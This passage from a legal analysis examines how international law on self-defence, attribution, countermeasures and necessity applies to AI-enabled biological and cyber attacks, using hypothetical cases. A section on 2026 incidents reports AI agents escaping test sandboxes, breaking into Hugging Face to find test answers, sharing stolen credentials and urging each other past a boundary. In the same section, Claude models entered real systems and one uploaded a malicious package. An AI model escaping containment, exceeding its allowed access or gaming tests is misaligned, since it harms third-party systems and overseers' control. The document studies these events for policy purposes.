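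A working group created in 2022 has made some progress. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that by late August delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5 percent of a draft report. The passage on verification was nearly finished, but it deals only with what future discussions might cover, so even full agreement would not create an inspectorate.

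The last session under the group's mandate opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026. Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates in a message that the Convention had no way to verify compliance and no permanent body to assess scientific developments (*UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, The Brussels Times, 2026). He also warned that AI and other technologies were making the means of developing biological weapons easier to obtain. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, had said in August that the whole process "risks imploding" without agreement.

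A verification system would be most useful when one State accuses another. A record of a laboratory's normal work would make suspicious changes easier to spot and false accusations easier to refute. The system would probably be of little use against twelve people working in secret with rented computers.

### Whether the rules cover the AI model

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention covers a pathogen made with AI, because it applies to biological agents "whatever their origin or method of production". It is less clear whether the AI model is itself a prohibited item.

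The argument that Article I covers an AI model relies on the article's second part, which bans "weapons, equipment or means of delivery" that are "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes or in armed conflict". The article does not limit "equipment" to physical objects. A model that a State trained solely to plan the release of a pathogen would serve the same purpose as a purpose-built spraying device, and it would be odd to ban only the device.

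The argument against treating an AI model as prohibited equipment is that the equipment must be designed to *use* a biological agent, and a model that helps somebody make a pathogen helps at an earlier stage. General-purpose models fit the wording even less well, since companies design them for many peaceful tasks. If occasional usefulness to an attacker were enough, ordinary laboratory instruments would be prohibited too. The Convention also binds States, so a company that publishes an open-weight model does not itself breach it.

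The case against seems stronger for general-purpose models. The answer may hardly matter for a State's own weapons programme, because a State that uses any model to create a pathogen for hostile purposes is already developing a biological weapon, which Article I forbids. The gap arises when a State merely allows a company to release a capable model to the public. Resolution 1540 might help, because it requires controls on technology that could be used to design biological weapons, but only if a relevant treaty or arrangement covers that technology or a government has put it on its control list. The 1925 Protocol does not help, because it covers only use in war.

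Even if a model were prohibited equipment, possessing it would not be an armed attack. A government that wants to bomb the computers running it would need another legal basis.

### Case 2

State B's doctors and police will have evidence long before a UN team does. The group's announcement of a second release is a strong sign that the first was deliberate, but State B should still verify the claim, because extremists could take credit for a natural outbreak. It can check whether the announcement contained facts that nobody else knew, such as where the first release took place. Matching samples found in the group's possession and records of its planning would also help, though some of those records may be in State C. Because the group ran the model itself, there may be no AI company with a log of its questions, and the firm that rented out the servers may know only who paid.

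If this evidence holds up, State B can conclude that a deliberate release killed 3,000 people and that its scale and effects were those of an armed attack. The use of AI does not change that conclusion. Governments that believe only a State can commit an armed attack would still not call it one, but that dispute is about who was responsible.

Article 51 does not oblige State B to wait for a UN investigation, and it could hardly wait five months with a second release threatened. But it should request an investigation immediately, because the guidelines entitle it to duplicates of the team's samples and other governments are more likely to believe a finding that did not come from State B alone.

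If the group had made no announcement and the disease were already common in the region, State B might strongly suspect an attack, but the same 3,000 deaths would not yet be enough for it to claim self-defence. If the pathogen had instead escaped early while the group was preparing an attack, State B could argue that anyone preparing such a weapon should expect a leak, but the deaths would look more like a terrible crime than an armed attack. The release that the group had announced would then be the first attack, and State B would have to ask whether it could use force to prevent it.

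## Finding who is responsible: States, armed groups, AI companies and systems that act alone

Even if an event was grave enough to be an armed attack, State B must still establish whom it may act against. Engineers can trace the damage to particular machines, and police or intelligence services can trace the machines to the people who ran them. Whether those people acted for a government is a separate legal question, called attribution, which even excellent forensic work may not settle. If no government was behind the attack, State B must determine whether it may lawfully defend itself against a private group on another country's territory. If AI agents acted without anyone's direction, there may be no attacker.

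### When an act counts as a State's

The rules for attributing conduct to a state are in the *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. Courts and governments treat most of these rules as customary law, even though the Articles are not a treaty.

Under Article 4, a State is responsible for its organs, which include its armed forces, intelligence services and police. Article 5 adds private bodies that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, such as a security firm that runs a prison. Article 7 makes the State responsible even when an official exceeds their authority or disobeys orders. In Case 1, State A's own armed forces deployed the AI agents, so State A could not escape responsibility by proving that the agents had not followed their instructions.

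Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* describes the actions of AI agents as "not directly attributable to a state". That is right for agents that a company or a criminal runs, but too broad for agents that an army runs, because attribution depends on the people who deployed them, and the software is legally their tool. Some scholars would treat a fully autonomous weapon as if it were a State organ, but this seems unnecessary while officials still decide whether to use it.

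Governments often work through people who hold no office. Article 8 attributes the conduct of private persons to a State if they act on its instructions or under its direction or control, but courts have disagreed about how much control is required. In the Nicaragua case, the ICJ declined to hold the United States responsible for abuses by the Contra rebels it supported, because nobody had shown that the US government had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses happened.

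In 1999 the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted a looser test in the *Tadić* case. Under this test, a State was responsible for the acts of an organised armed group if it had "overall control" of the group, meaning that it financed or equipped the group and also helped to plan its military activity. The State did not have to direct each operation. The ICJ rejected that test for State responsibility in 2007. It held that the massacre at Srebrenica was not Serbia's own act, although Serbia had breached its duty to try to prevent genocide.

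Suppose State A gave an organised hacking group money, an AI model and a general plan to disrupt State B's public services, and the group then chose to shut down a hospital network. Under the overall control test, State B could probably attribute the attack to State A. Under the effective control test, it would need evidence that State A directed the hospital operation. Critics reasonably object that the effective control test gives governments a reason to use proxies and avoid learning what they do. But the overall control test could lead to war over an operation that the accused government neither ordered nor knew about. State B's lawyers should prepare to meet the effective control test, because the ICJ has applied it twice.

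AI agents make effective control harder to prove. A group can give its agents a broad goal and let them choose the targets, so there may be no order to attack a particular hospital. The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001) deals with people who go beyond their instructions, and its reasoning extends fairly easily to software. A State that gives outsiders lawful instructions does not generally assume the risk that they will act unlawfully in carrying out those instructions, but a State with effective control of an operation remains responsible even if they ignore particular instructions. So if a ministry hired a firm to test the national grid, the State would not usually be responsible for the firm's agents straying into foreign networks, but it would be if the ministry were running a covert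 attack through the firm.

A State can also become responsible for conduct after it has begun. Article 11 covers conduct that a State "acknowledges and adopts" as its own, which requires more than praise. In 1979 Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran. The ICJ did not treat the seizure itself as Iran's act, but Iran's leaders then endorsed the occupation and decided to prolong it, which made the occupation an act of the State. A government would be in much the same position as Iran if it found that a private group's AI agents had disabled a rival's grid and then protected the servers to keep the grid down.

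### Proof, and what a mistake costs

The ICJ has never set a single standard of proof for self-defence. It has asked for "convincing" evidence in some cases and "conclusive" evidence in others, and in 2007 it required "fully conclusive" evidence for charges of exceptional gravity. In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), about British warships that struck mines in Albanian waters, it allowed more use of inference when another State controls the place where the evidence is, provided the inferences leave no room for reasonable doubt. State B could rely on this ruling if the servers were in another State that refused access.

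The *Oil Platforms* case shows how much proof the Court can demand. The United States destroyed Iranian oil platforms after a missile hit one ship and a mine hit another. It noted that other mines in the area had serial numbers matching known Iranian mines. The Court called this "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", and found that the United States had not proved Iran's responsibility for the missile either. Investigators who find a State's known code or tools in a cyber attack have similar evidence, but it may be weaker, because anyone can copy code and an open-weight model does not identify its user.

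Ministers may have only days to decide how to respond, years before a court applies these standards. An article in The National describes proof as the bigger problem in cyber operations, because attackers route them through third countries and a claim of self-defence remains credible only for a short time. The United States and Britain maintain that international law does not require a State to publish its evidence. State B should still keep a record of what it knew and when, because other governments will judge its decision on that basis.

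Lawyers disagree about whether a mistake can excuse State B for striking the wrong country. On the strict view, an honest mistake is no defence, because Article 51 of the UN Charter requires an armed attack to have occurred. *Oil Platforms* gives this view some support, because the Court described the requirement of necessity as "strict and objective". The more forgiving view excuses a mistake that was honest and reasonable. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* would judge a State's decision by the information the State had at the time.

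In the best-known example, the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking aircraft in July 1988 and shot it down, killing 290 people. The United States treated the shooting as a mistaken act of self-defence, and several other governments seemed to accept that such a mistake might not break the law. In 1996 the United States agreed to compensate the victims' families without accepting legal liability.

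In that incident, a crew that believed it was under attack made its decision within minutes. A government that spends a week choosing a target has a much weaker claim to the same excuse. On the strict view, it would have used force unlawfully against an innocent State and would owe reparation. If its strike was grave enough, the innocent State could respond in self-defence. Even if the law excused the mistake, the State being bombed could not quickly tell that the strike was a mistake, and both governments could sincerely believe they were defending themselves.

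### Groups with no State behind them

After al-Qaeda killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States on 11 September 2001, the Security Council recognised the right of self-defence in resolutions that did not blame any State. NATO invoked its mutual defence clause, and few governments objected when the United States and its allies used force in Afghanistan. Many lawyers concluded that a private group can commit an armed attack. Others think the United States received this support because the Taliban, who governed most of Afghanistan, had sheltered al-Qaeda. In their view, an armed attack must still be linked to a State.

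The ICJ has been cautious since then. Israel relied partly on self-defence to justify the barrier it was building in the West Bank. In its 2004 advisory opinion on the wall, the Court described self-defence as a right that arises when one State attacks another, and noted that Israel did not attribute the attacks to a foreign State. It also distinguished the situation from the one after 11 September because the threat came from territory Israel itself controlled. Several judges disagreed with the Court's reading of Article 51, since the text does not say that the attacker must be a State.

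A year later, in *Democratic Republic of the Congo v Uganda*, the Court declined to decide whether, and on what conditions, a State may defend itself against large-scale attacks by irregular forces. Uganda had sent troops into Congo and said it was defending itself against rebels based there. The Court found no satisfactory proof that Congo's government was involved in the rebels' attacks, so Uganda had no right of self-defence against Congo. The Court also observed that seizing airports and towns hundreds of kilometres from the border would hardly be proportionate to cross-border raids.

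Some governments fill the gap with the "unwilling or unable" doctrine, which allows a victim State to use force against a group on the territory of a State that will not or cannot stop the group. The United States gave this justification to the UN in September 2014 for strikes against the Islamic State group in Syria, and Australia, Canada and Turkey later made similar claims. Syria protested, Mexico and Brazil have questioned the doctrine, and no ICJ ruling endorses it.

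Without something like the doctrine, a group could kill thousands from a country with no working police force and remain beyond the victim State's reach. But the host State may have done nothing to the victim State, which decides for itself whether the host has tried hard enough to stop the group. In practice, powerful States make that judgement about weaker ones. An adviser should present the doctrine to ministers as a contested claim that important allies accept.

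The "unwilling or unable" doctrine fits data centres less well than remote training camps. Governments have mostly relied on it where the host State had lost control of territory. A State with a large data-centre industry usually has working courts and police that can order a firm to disconnect a customer. The State might still be "unable" in practice if nobody can identify the right servers, or if the group moves its model to new ones faster than officials can act, but bombing a building would do little about either problem.

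### Models, hosting and rented servers

An AI-enabled attack may depend on several businesses that know nothing about it. One company trains a model and publishes its weights, another hosts the files for download, and a third rents out the computers. None of them can breach the ban on the use of force, because it binds only States. A government licence to train models does not make a company an organ of the State.

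The Nicaragua ruling is the closest guide to how the law treats a government that supplies such help itself. The Court held that merely funding the Contras was unlawful intervention in Nicaragua's affairs but not a use of force, while arming and training them was a use of force but not an armed attack. A State that gave an armed group a model adapted for attacks on power grids would resemble one that supplied weapons. The victim State could demand that it stop and pay compensation, but could not bomb it in self-defence for the supply alone.

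Publishing an open-weight model is further removed from violence than handing over rifles, because the publisher does not choose who receives it and most users have peaceful purposes. Renting out ordinary servers is even further removed. It would be hard to call a general release of a model a use of force, even if the publisher were a State laboratory, unless the State meant a particular group to use the model.

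The analogy with arms is imperfect because a capable model, unlike a rifle, may select targets and carry out a plan, work for which rebels once needed trained fighters. Sir Robert Jennings, the British judge who dissented in the Nicaragua case, agreed that providing arms could not by itself be an armed attack, but thought it could be an important part of one when combined with other involvement. A State that supplied the model, ran it on its own computers and passed the group information about State B's grid during the operation might fit that description. If State officials launched the agents themselves, the analogy would no longer apply, because the State would be carrying out the attack.

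### The host State's duty of care

A State that took no part in an attack may still be responsible for failing to prevent it. In *Corfu Channel*, the ICJ held Albania responsible without deciding who had laid the mines, because Albania must have known about them and gave no warning. The case established that a State must not knowingly allow others to use its territory to violate another State's rights. This is a duty of due diligence, so the State must make reasonable efforts to prevent such use but is not required to succeed.

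Governments disagree about whether the duty binds them in cyberspace. France, Germany and the Netherlands say that it does. The United States, Britain and Israel doubt that it has become a binding rule there, although UN members have endorsed a voluntary version. Just Security's article says that international law "arguably" requires States to take care when they allow AI agents to be developed and deployed on their territory, including against malfunctions, and that qualification is fair given the disagreement. A draft treaty on superintelligence would impose controls on AI development, but it does not bind any State.

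What counts as reasonable depends on what a State knows and what it can do. Once State B sends State C the addresses of machines that are running an attack, State C has to investigate and use the powers it has, but it does not have to inspect every rented server. Whether a general warning is enough is less clear. A government whose companies have publicly disclosed that their agents escaped can hardly claim that it did not foresee the risk, but Albania's responsibility rested on its knowledge of particular mines.

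If State C ignored State B's warning, it would be responsible for breaching this duty, not for the attack itself, and State B could consider measures short of force against it. That failure would justify using force on State C's territory only under the "unwilling or unable" doctrine, and even then the target would be the group.

### The agent escapes of 2026

Attribution rules assume that somebody decided to act. In 2026, two AI developers disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems without being told to attack those organisations.

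OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. The company had removed some of the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. The models could install software packages only through an internal server, but they found a previously unknown flaw in that server and used it to reach the internet. They then looked for the test answers on Hugging Face.

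OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 2026) explains how agents that were supposed to work alone began to cooperate. They left messages for one another on the internal server, where they shared stolen credentials and divided up the work. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the tasks the agents discussed on the server, 93 percent were among those 198. At one point an agent paused because the system it was about to enter was not part of the exercise. Another agent wrote "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. OpenAI describes these as dangerous actions "that no human directed".

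When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, it could not tell who was responsible. According to HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026), a law firm's analysis, it could say only that the attacker seemed to be using an automated framework and a model it could not identify. It found out when OpenAI came forward five days later, ten days after the agents had first run code on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI says that its own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July and that it linked the alert to the intrusion the next day. This is hard to reconcile with California's complaint, which says that OpenAI learned from Hugging Face that it had lost control. The discrepancy could matter in any legal case about what OpenAI knew.

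Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) followed on 30 July. The company had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its Claude models entered the real systems of three organisations. The models were playing "capture the flag", an exercise in which they break into a fictional network to find hidden information. They had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access.

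Of the three models involved, the oldest recognised that its target was real and carried on. Another persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation and uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry. Fifteen real systems ran the package. The newest scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real. Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed the intrusions, the earliest of which dated from April.

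Governments have so far handled these incidents as regulators. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) describes them as the first test of the European Union's enforcement powers. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could open as early as December, with fines of up to 3 percent of annual sales. Regulation is a sensible response to intrusions that killed nobody. But if the same kind of attack hit a hospital system, it would look much the same to the defenders in the first days, and a government with a hostile neighbour might already suspect that neighbour.

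### RAND's exercise with an unknown attacker

RAND, an American research organisation, has studied how officials might behave in that situation. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour exercise run four times, starting in the spring of 2025. In each run, 11 to 14 participants played senior members of the US National Security Council advising the president. Across the four runs, 17 participants were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

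In the first half of the exercise, a cyber attack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country. Nobody knows who is behind it, and there are reports of similar attacks abroad. In the second half, a week later, the participants learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading through computer systems worldwide, with no known motive.

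The participants' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted a forceful response to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If they blamed a rogue AI system, they wanted to cooperate rapidly with China to lock down networks. They saw that these responses were incompatible, because the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help.

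They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, and suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. But fear of further attacks pushed them towards more aggressive responses. This is worrying because governments may feel the most pressure to act when they know least about their attacker.

The exercise doesn't predict what a real government would do. All four runs used essentially the same American scenario, and two thirds of the participants were analysts. RAND also told them after a week who or what was responsible, which no real government can count on. Still, the legal position depends on who or what was responsible, as the participants' advice did. The same 26 deaths could support a claim of self-defence against a State, a disputed claim against a terrorist group, and perhaps no claim at all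 if nobody had attacked.

### Case 2: the group and the rented servers

The twelve people in Case 2 held no office and, as far as anyone knows, followed no government's instructions. State C has not endorsed what they did. None of the rules of attribution makes the release an act of State C, so State B has no right of self-defence against State C and could not lawfully attack its armed forces or government buildings. Prosecutors and regulators are responsible for dealing with the company that published the model and the firm that rented out the servers.

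The remaining option is force against the group itself. With 3,000 dead and a second release announced, the facts support the view that a private group can commit an armed attack about as strongly as they could. The situation still differs from Afghanistan in 2001, because the Taliban knew whom they were sheltering, while State C may have learned about the group only when State B told it. Finding any members of the group who are in State B is a job for State B's own police.

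State B should therefore first give State C the servers' addresses and enough evidence to act on. It should ask State C to cut off the group's access and preserve the data, because the servers may hold the plan for the second release and a missile would destroy it. If State C did this within hours, State B could not justify using force there under the "unwilling or unable" doctrine.

Suppose State C replied that its courts needed six weeks, and State B expected the second release within days. Supporters of the doctrine could then argue that State C was unable to act in time. If the delay was unreasonable, lawyers who reject the doctrine would say only that State C had breached its duty of care. Supporters would still have to show that destroying the servers would help stop the release, which is doubtful if the group has already made the pathogen.

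The answer would change if State C's intelligence service had secretly given the group a model adapted for making pathogens. State C would then probably have used force unlawfully, but under the Nicaragua ruling it would not have committed an armed attack. If its officers had also chosen the target and directed the release, the attack would be State C's own, and State B could use force against State C in self-defence.

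### Case 3: the agents that nobody sent

The company whose agents disabled State B's hospitals in Case 3 is not an organ of State C, and no official told it to run the test. The company's conduct therefore does not count as State C's own act, and State C is not responsible for the deaths on that basis. Looking for a private attacker could help State B in Case 2, but it does not help here, because the company's staff did not mean to attack anyone and the agents are not legal persons.

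Even if the definition of an armed attack doesn't require intent, sixty deaths are not enough, because somebody must still have carried out an attack. Treating a company's accident as an attack would give States a right to use force after a dam failure or a chemical leak. State B would do better to treat the deaths as a disaster, possibly caused by the company's negligence, and demand immediate help from the company and State C in stopping the agents. State C's duty of care is clearest once it receives that demand.

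If State C's army had run the test in its own laboratory, the agents' conduct would be attributable to State C, even though they exceeded their instructions. Under Buchan's argument that a State can breach the ban on force without intent, State C would then be responsible for an unlawful use of force if a reasonable State could have expected the escape. That would be difficult to deny after the disclosures of July 2026. State B's claim to have suffered an armed attack would still be doubtful, because the agents' operation was not aimed at State B and the death toll of sixty was much lower than in Case 1.

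State C could also worsen its position after the event. Suppose its intelligence service found the agents inside State B's hospital networks and told the company to leave them there because the access might be useful. Buchan thinks that placing software capable of an attack in another State's networks is not by itself a use of force. But if State C knew that the agents were still disabling hospitals and deliberately kept the agents running, it would adopt the operation as its own, and State B could attribute the deaths that followed to State C.

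## Choosing the legal basis for a response: armed conflict, self-defence, countermeasures or policing

Once State B knows what happened and who was responsible, an announcement by its ministers that the country is at war would settle very little. Whether the law of armed conflict applies depends on the facts, and whether State B may use force abroad depends on the UN Charter. Russia called its 2022 invasion of Ukraine a "special military operation", but the law of armed conflict still applied.

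The adviser has to decide whether an armed conflict exists, and then which responses are open to State B. It makes sense to consider the mildest first, because force in self-defence is lawful only if milder measures would fail.

### When an armed conflict begins

No international authority decides whether an armed conflict exists, so the parties must judge for themselves. The usual test comes from the Yugoslavia tribunal's 1995 decision in the *Tadić* case, quoted in *Armed conflict*, part of the case-law database kept by the tribunal's successor, the IRMCT. Under that test, an armed conflict exists "whenever there is a resort to armed force between States". Fighting between a government and an armed group counts only if the group is organised and there is "protracted armed violence".

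The threshold for an armed conflict between States is very low. According to the ICRC's *How is the term "armed conflict" defined in international humanitarian law?* (2024), even a minor skirmish or an unanswered attack is enough. But the force must be a hostile act by a State, which rules out accidents and the acts of private persons. The low threshold means that the Geneva Conventions protect people, such as captured soldiers, from the first day of fighting. It also means that a border clash can start an armed conflict without being grave enough, in most governments' view, to give the victim State a right of self-defence.

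Experts generally agree that a cyber operation can start an armed conflict by itself if its physical effects resemble those of conventional weapons. They disagree about operations that only stop systems from working. Just Security's *Technology and the ICRC's GC IV 2025 Commentary* reviews the ICRC's new guide to the Fourth Geneva Convention, which protects civilians, and agrees with the ICRC that this question is unsettled.

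*International Armed Conflicts in Cyberspace* (Kis Kelemen, 2025) examines what governments count as an "attack" under the law of armed conflict. In its classification, twelve governments count some loss of function as enough, seven of them even if reinstalling software would fix it. Ten others look for physical damage or for effects like those of conventional weapons. Kis Kelemen concludes that some physical damage is still necessary, because States have not agreed on anything broader.

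That is a reasonable reading of a divided record, but a government should apply it carefully. If State B is unsure whether an armed conflict exists, the safest course is to give people the protections of the law of armed conflict without relying on its permission to kill enemy fighters. CADE's *ICRC calls for stronger application of international humanitarian law to cyber operations* (2026) reports that in July the ICRC was still urging States to develop a shared understanding of how this law applies to cyber operations.

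When the opponent is a group, courts look for signs of organisation such as a command structure, a headquarters, control of territory, and the ability to plan operations or negotiate a ceasefire. They judge intensity by the number and length of the clashes, the weapons, the casualties and the destruction. No single sign is essential. The ICRC sets no minimum duration, but considers it "extremely unlikely" that a single use of force would be intense enough.

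A group that exists only online is especially hard to classify, because its leaders may have no means of making members obey the law of armed conflict. AI agents complicate classification further because they could let a few people keep up operations that once needed a large force. The violence would then be more intense, but the group would be no better organised.

If a State has overall control of a group, the ICRC treats the group's fighting against another State as a conflict between the two States. This classification may apply even if the controlling State would not be responsible for a particular attack under the ICJ's stricter test of effective control.

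The ICRC also holds that a State starts an international armed conflict if it uses force on another State's territory without consent, even if it targets only a private group there. Some lawyers disagree. On the ICRC's view, if State B bombed rented servers in State C without State C's consent, it would be in an armed conflict with State C, even if it were targeting only the customers using the servers. State C's forces could then lawfully attack State B's military objectives.

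### What a State gains and loses by calling it a war

In 2022, ransomware attacks on Costa Rica disabled its tax and customs systems and blocked health officials' access to medical records. The damage reached $125 million in the first 48 hours, and the government spoke of a "state of war". Kis Kelemen asks whether such serious harm should make States reconsider the threshold. But the alleged attackers were two criminal organisations, Conti and Hive. Unless a State was behind the attacks, they could not have started a conflict between States, regardless of how the government described them.

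The law of armed conflict is attractive as a legal basis because it sets looser limits on killing and detention. Soldiers may attack enemy fighters without first trying to arrest them, and may hold prisoners of war without trial until the fighting ends. Outside armed conflict, human rights law allows police to kill intentionally only when this is strictly unavoidable to protect life, and detainees have a right to go before a judge.

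In a war between States, though, both sides gain the same freedoms. State B's bases would become lawful targets, and State B could not prosecute captured enemy soldiers merely for fighting. Members of a private group could still be prosecuted for fighting, but being treated as an army may give them the publicity they want.

State B would also gain less than ministers might expect, because police could already shoot to kill under human rights law if a member of the group in Case 2 were about to release a pathogen in a railway station and nothing else would stop the release.

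### Prosecution and police cooperation

Criminal law reaches further across borders than states may assume in an emergency. The 1997 convention on terrorist bombings also covers devices that spread biological agents, and a party that finds a suspect on its territory must extradite or prosecute them. Parties to the 2001 Budapest Convention on Cybercrime must be able to preserve computer data quickly at another party's request, and each keeps a contact point available 24 hours a day.

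State B needs this kind of help to secure the servers in Case 2. But the treaties bind State C only if it has joined them, and even then a request for a server's contents can take months. The treaties would be less useful in Case 1, since State A is unlikely to hand over officers who were following its orders.

### Retorsion and countermeasures

Retorsion is an unfriendly act that breaks no legal obligation, such as expelling diplomats. A State may use it without proving that anyone broke the law. CCDCOE's *Scenario 17*, part of an online legal guide from NATO's cyber defence centre, considers responses that a victim's allies might make, which include publicly blaming the attacker, banning individuals from travelling and freezing their assets. Freezing a central bank's reserves may go beyond retorsion, because it could violate the immunity that States owe one another.

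Countermeasures allow a State to respond by breaching an obligation it owes to another State. State B might suspend an aviation agreement with State A, or break into the servers that control State A's agents and disable them. The International Law Commission's Articles set the conditions, and the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *Countermeasures in Cyberspace* (2024) applies them to cyber operations. Countermeasures must respond to an earlier wrongful act and target the State responsible for it. They must aim to make that State stop and repair the harm, not to punish it. They must also be proportionate to the injury, temporary and as reversible as possible, and they may not involve force.

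State B should normally call on State A to stop, announce its countermeasures and offer to negotiate. Urgent cases are an exception, and Austria's published position, reproduced in the CCDCOE guide, says that cyber countermeasures may be especially likely to need it. This is sensible, since a warning could give State A time to move its agents to other servers. But acting quickly makes mistakes more likely. Courts tend to look for "clear and convincing evidence", according to the CCDCOE guide, and a State that acts on an unfounded accusation may itself be responsible for a wrongful act.

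Countermeasures work less well against a State that merely hosts the servers. CCDCOE's *Scenario 06* lists New Zealand and Canada among the States that regard the host State's duty of care in cyberspace as voluntary. If they are right, State C's failure to stop the group in Case 2 would not in itself be a wrongful act, and State B would have no basis for countermeasures against State C.

Small States may also lack the means to take cyber countermeasures. Chatham House's *Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace* (2024) concludes that uninjured States may not take countermeasures on a victim's behalf, but may help the victim take its own. Austria would allow uninjured States to take countermeasures if the attacker had breached an obligation owed to the whole international community, such as the ban on aggression.

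Developing powerful AI is rarely a wrongful act against a rival, so it rarely justifies countermeasures. Corn and Jensen, writing for the Lieber Institute, reach this conclusion about Chinese AI research, and the same reasoning would apply to State A's project in Case 4.

### The plea of necessity

The plea of necessity excuses a State's breach of an obligation when the breach is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. It is separate from the rule that self-defence must be necessary. Arimatsu and Schmitt's *The plea of necessity* (2021) calls the plea an "oft overlooked" response to hostile cyber operations.

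A State can plead necessity even if nobody has broken the law. CCDCOE's *Plea of necessity* explains that if private actors caused the danger, the State does not have to attribute their conduct to a government. The plea therefore suits runaway AI agents better than countermeasures or self-defence do. According to the same guide, Germany holds that necessity may permit active counter-operations even where the conditions for countermeasures or self-defence are not met.

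The conditions for pleading necessity are strict. State B could not rely on the plea to shut the agents down without permission if State C or the company could do so in time. It also could not rely on the plea if it helped to create the danger or if its response would seriously damage another State's essential interests. *Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures* gives the example of a State that responds to a cyber operation by shutting down foreign infrastructure on which a whole region's communications depend. A valid countermeasure against one State would not excuse the harm to its neighbours, so the acting State might need to plead necessity towards them.

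State B may owe compensation even if its plea succeeds. Most lawyers also reject the plea as an excuse for using force, because it would let governments bypass the limits on self-defence. State B might therefore be able to disable agents remotely, but it could not bomb the building that houses them.

### Security Council action

Besides authorising sanctions or force, the Security Council can take measures that suspend a State's right of self-defence. Roscini (2026), in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*, argues that measures suspend the right only if they are effective in maintaining peace, whatever form they take. A resolution condemning State A would not suspend State B's right to defend itself while the blackout continued, but sanctions might if they made State A withdraw its agents. Article 51 does not specify who decides whether the measures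 are effective, so the two governments would probably disagree.

### Necessity and proportionality in self-defence

Even after an armed attack, customary law requires force in self-defence to be necessary and proportionate. *Exploring the Necessity and Proportionality of Self-Defense in the Cyber Context* (O'Meara, 2025) describes force as a last resort. If firewalls, a software patch or a counter-operation short of force would reliably stop the attack, missiles and destructive code are unnecessary. The victim need not try measures it can reasonably expect to fail.

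Defensive force must also be directed at the source of the attack. O'Meara concludes that a State may not use force if it cannot identify its attacker, even when an armed attack has plainly occurred. Code that copies itself from one network to another will usually fail the requirement too, because the defender cannot confine it to the attacker's systems.

Necessity depends partly on timing. If an attack is under way, there is a strong presumption that peaceful measures are inadequate. If it has ended, the victim State generally has to show that more attacks are likely, or its response may be an unlawful reprisal. In the Nicaragua case, the ICJ found that the American measures were unnecessary partly because they began months after the rebel offensive in El Salvador had failed. Roscini allows some delay, for example while a State establishes who attacked it, and leaves some room for a reasonably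 prompt response after an attack has ended. But if no further attack is likely, it is hard to see how the response would be defensive.

Cyber attacks blur this line because code can run in seconds and leave a country without power for days. If State A's agents keep shutting down substations as engineers repair them, destroying the agents' control servers may restore power. If the agents have already finished and the engineers are waiting for new transformers, bombing State A will not restore power any sooner.

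Proportionality limits the total amount of force. One view compares the response with the original attack. In *Oil Platforms*, the ICJ found that an American operation that destroyed two Iranian frigates and other vessels and aircraft was a disproportionate response to a mine that had damaged one ship without killing anyone. Most scholars instead compare the response with what is needed to stop the attack, and Roscini prefers this approach because a victim may need more force than its attacker used. The size of the response still matters, since a very large one suggests the aim has become punishment.

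On either view, State B does not have to limit its response to cyber operations, but it does have to consider how long its campaign lasts, how far it spreads, which targets and weapons it chooses, and how much total harm it causes. In the Falklands War, for example, Britain generally refrained from attacking military targets on the Argentine mainland. Proportionality in attack concerns civilian harm from a particular strike, whereas proportionality in self-defence covers the whole campaign, including harm to other States and the environment. If State B destroyed a data centre, it would have to count the effects on the centre's customers in third countries.

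O'Meara warns that a State may be unable to comply with the law if it cannot estimate how far its own malware will spread. O'Meara also advises States to limit their first cyber response until they know the full scale of the attack. This advice is sound, but governments will find it hard to follow while an attack is killing people.

### The report to the Security Council

States must immediately report any measures they take in self-defence to the Security Council, including cyber operations, and Schmitt's first *Tallinn Manual* has a separate rule on this. In its letter, State B should describe the armed attack, identify who was responsible, state what force it has used and explain why milder measures would not work.

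Failing to report an act of self-defence to the Security Council does not by itself make the act unlawful. But in the Nicaragua case, the ICJ treated the lack of a report as a sign that the United States might not have believed its own claim of self-defence. Reporting also does not make an invalid claim valid. Russia, for example, sent a report on the day it invaded Ukraine. The duty to report is particularly awkward for a government that wants to retaliate through a secret cyber operation, because it cannot report the operation and still deny it.

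### Using AI to judge necessity and proportionality

Roscini examines whether AI could help a government make these judgements. It could search intelligence for signs of another attack, simulate how an opponent might respond to sanctions, and estimate the civilian and environmental damage from different weapons. Because a State must use information reasonably available to it, access to such tools may also raise the standard of care that others expect of it.

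Roscini's main objection is that programmers may be unable to translate ideas such as reasonableness and excessiveness into code. This matters less with current language models, which can reason about such ideas in ordinary words. Roscini's point about evidence is stronger. Armed attacks since 1945 have been relatively few and differ greatly, so nobody can properly test whether a system predicts them well. American courts use software to predict whether defendants will reoffend, but there are many past cases of that kind.

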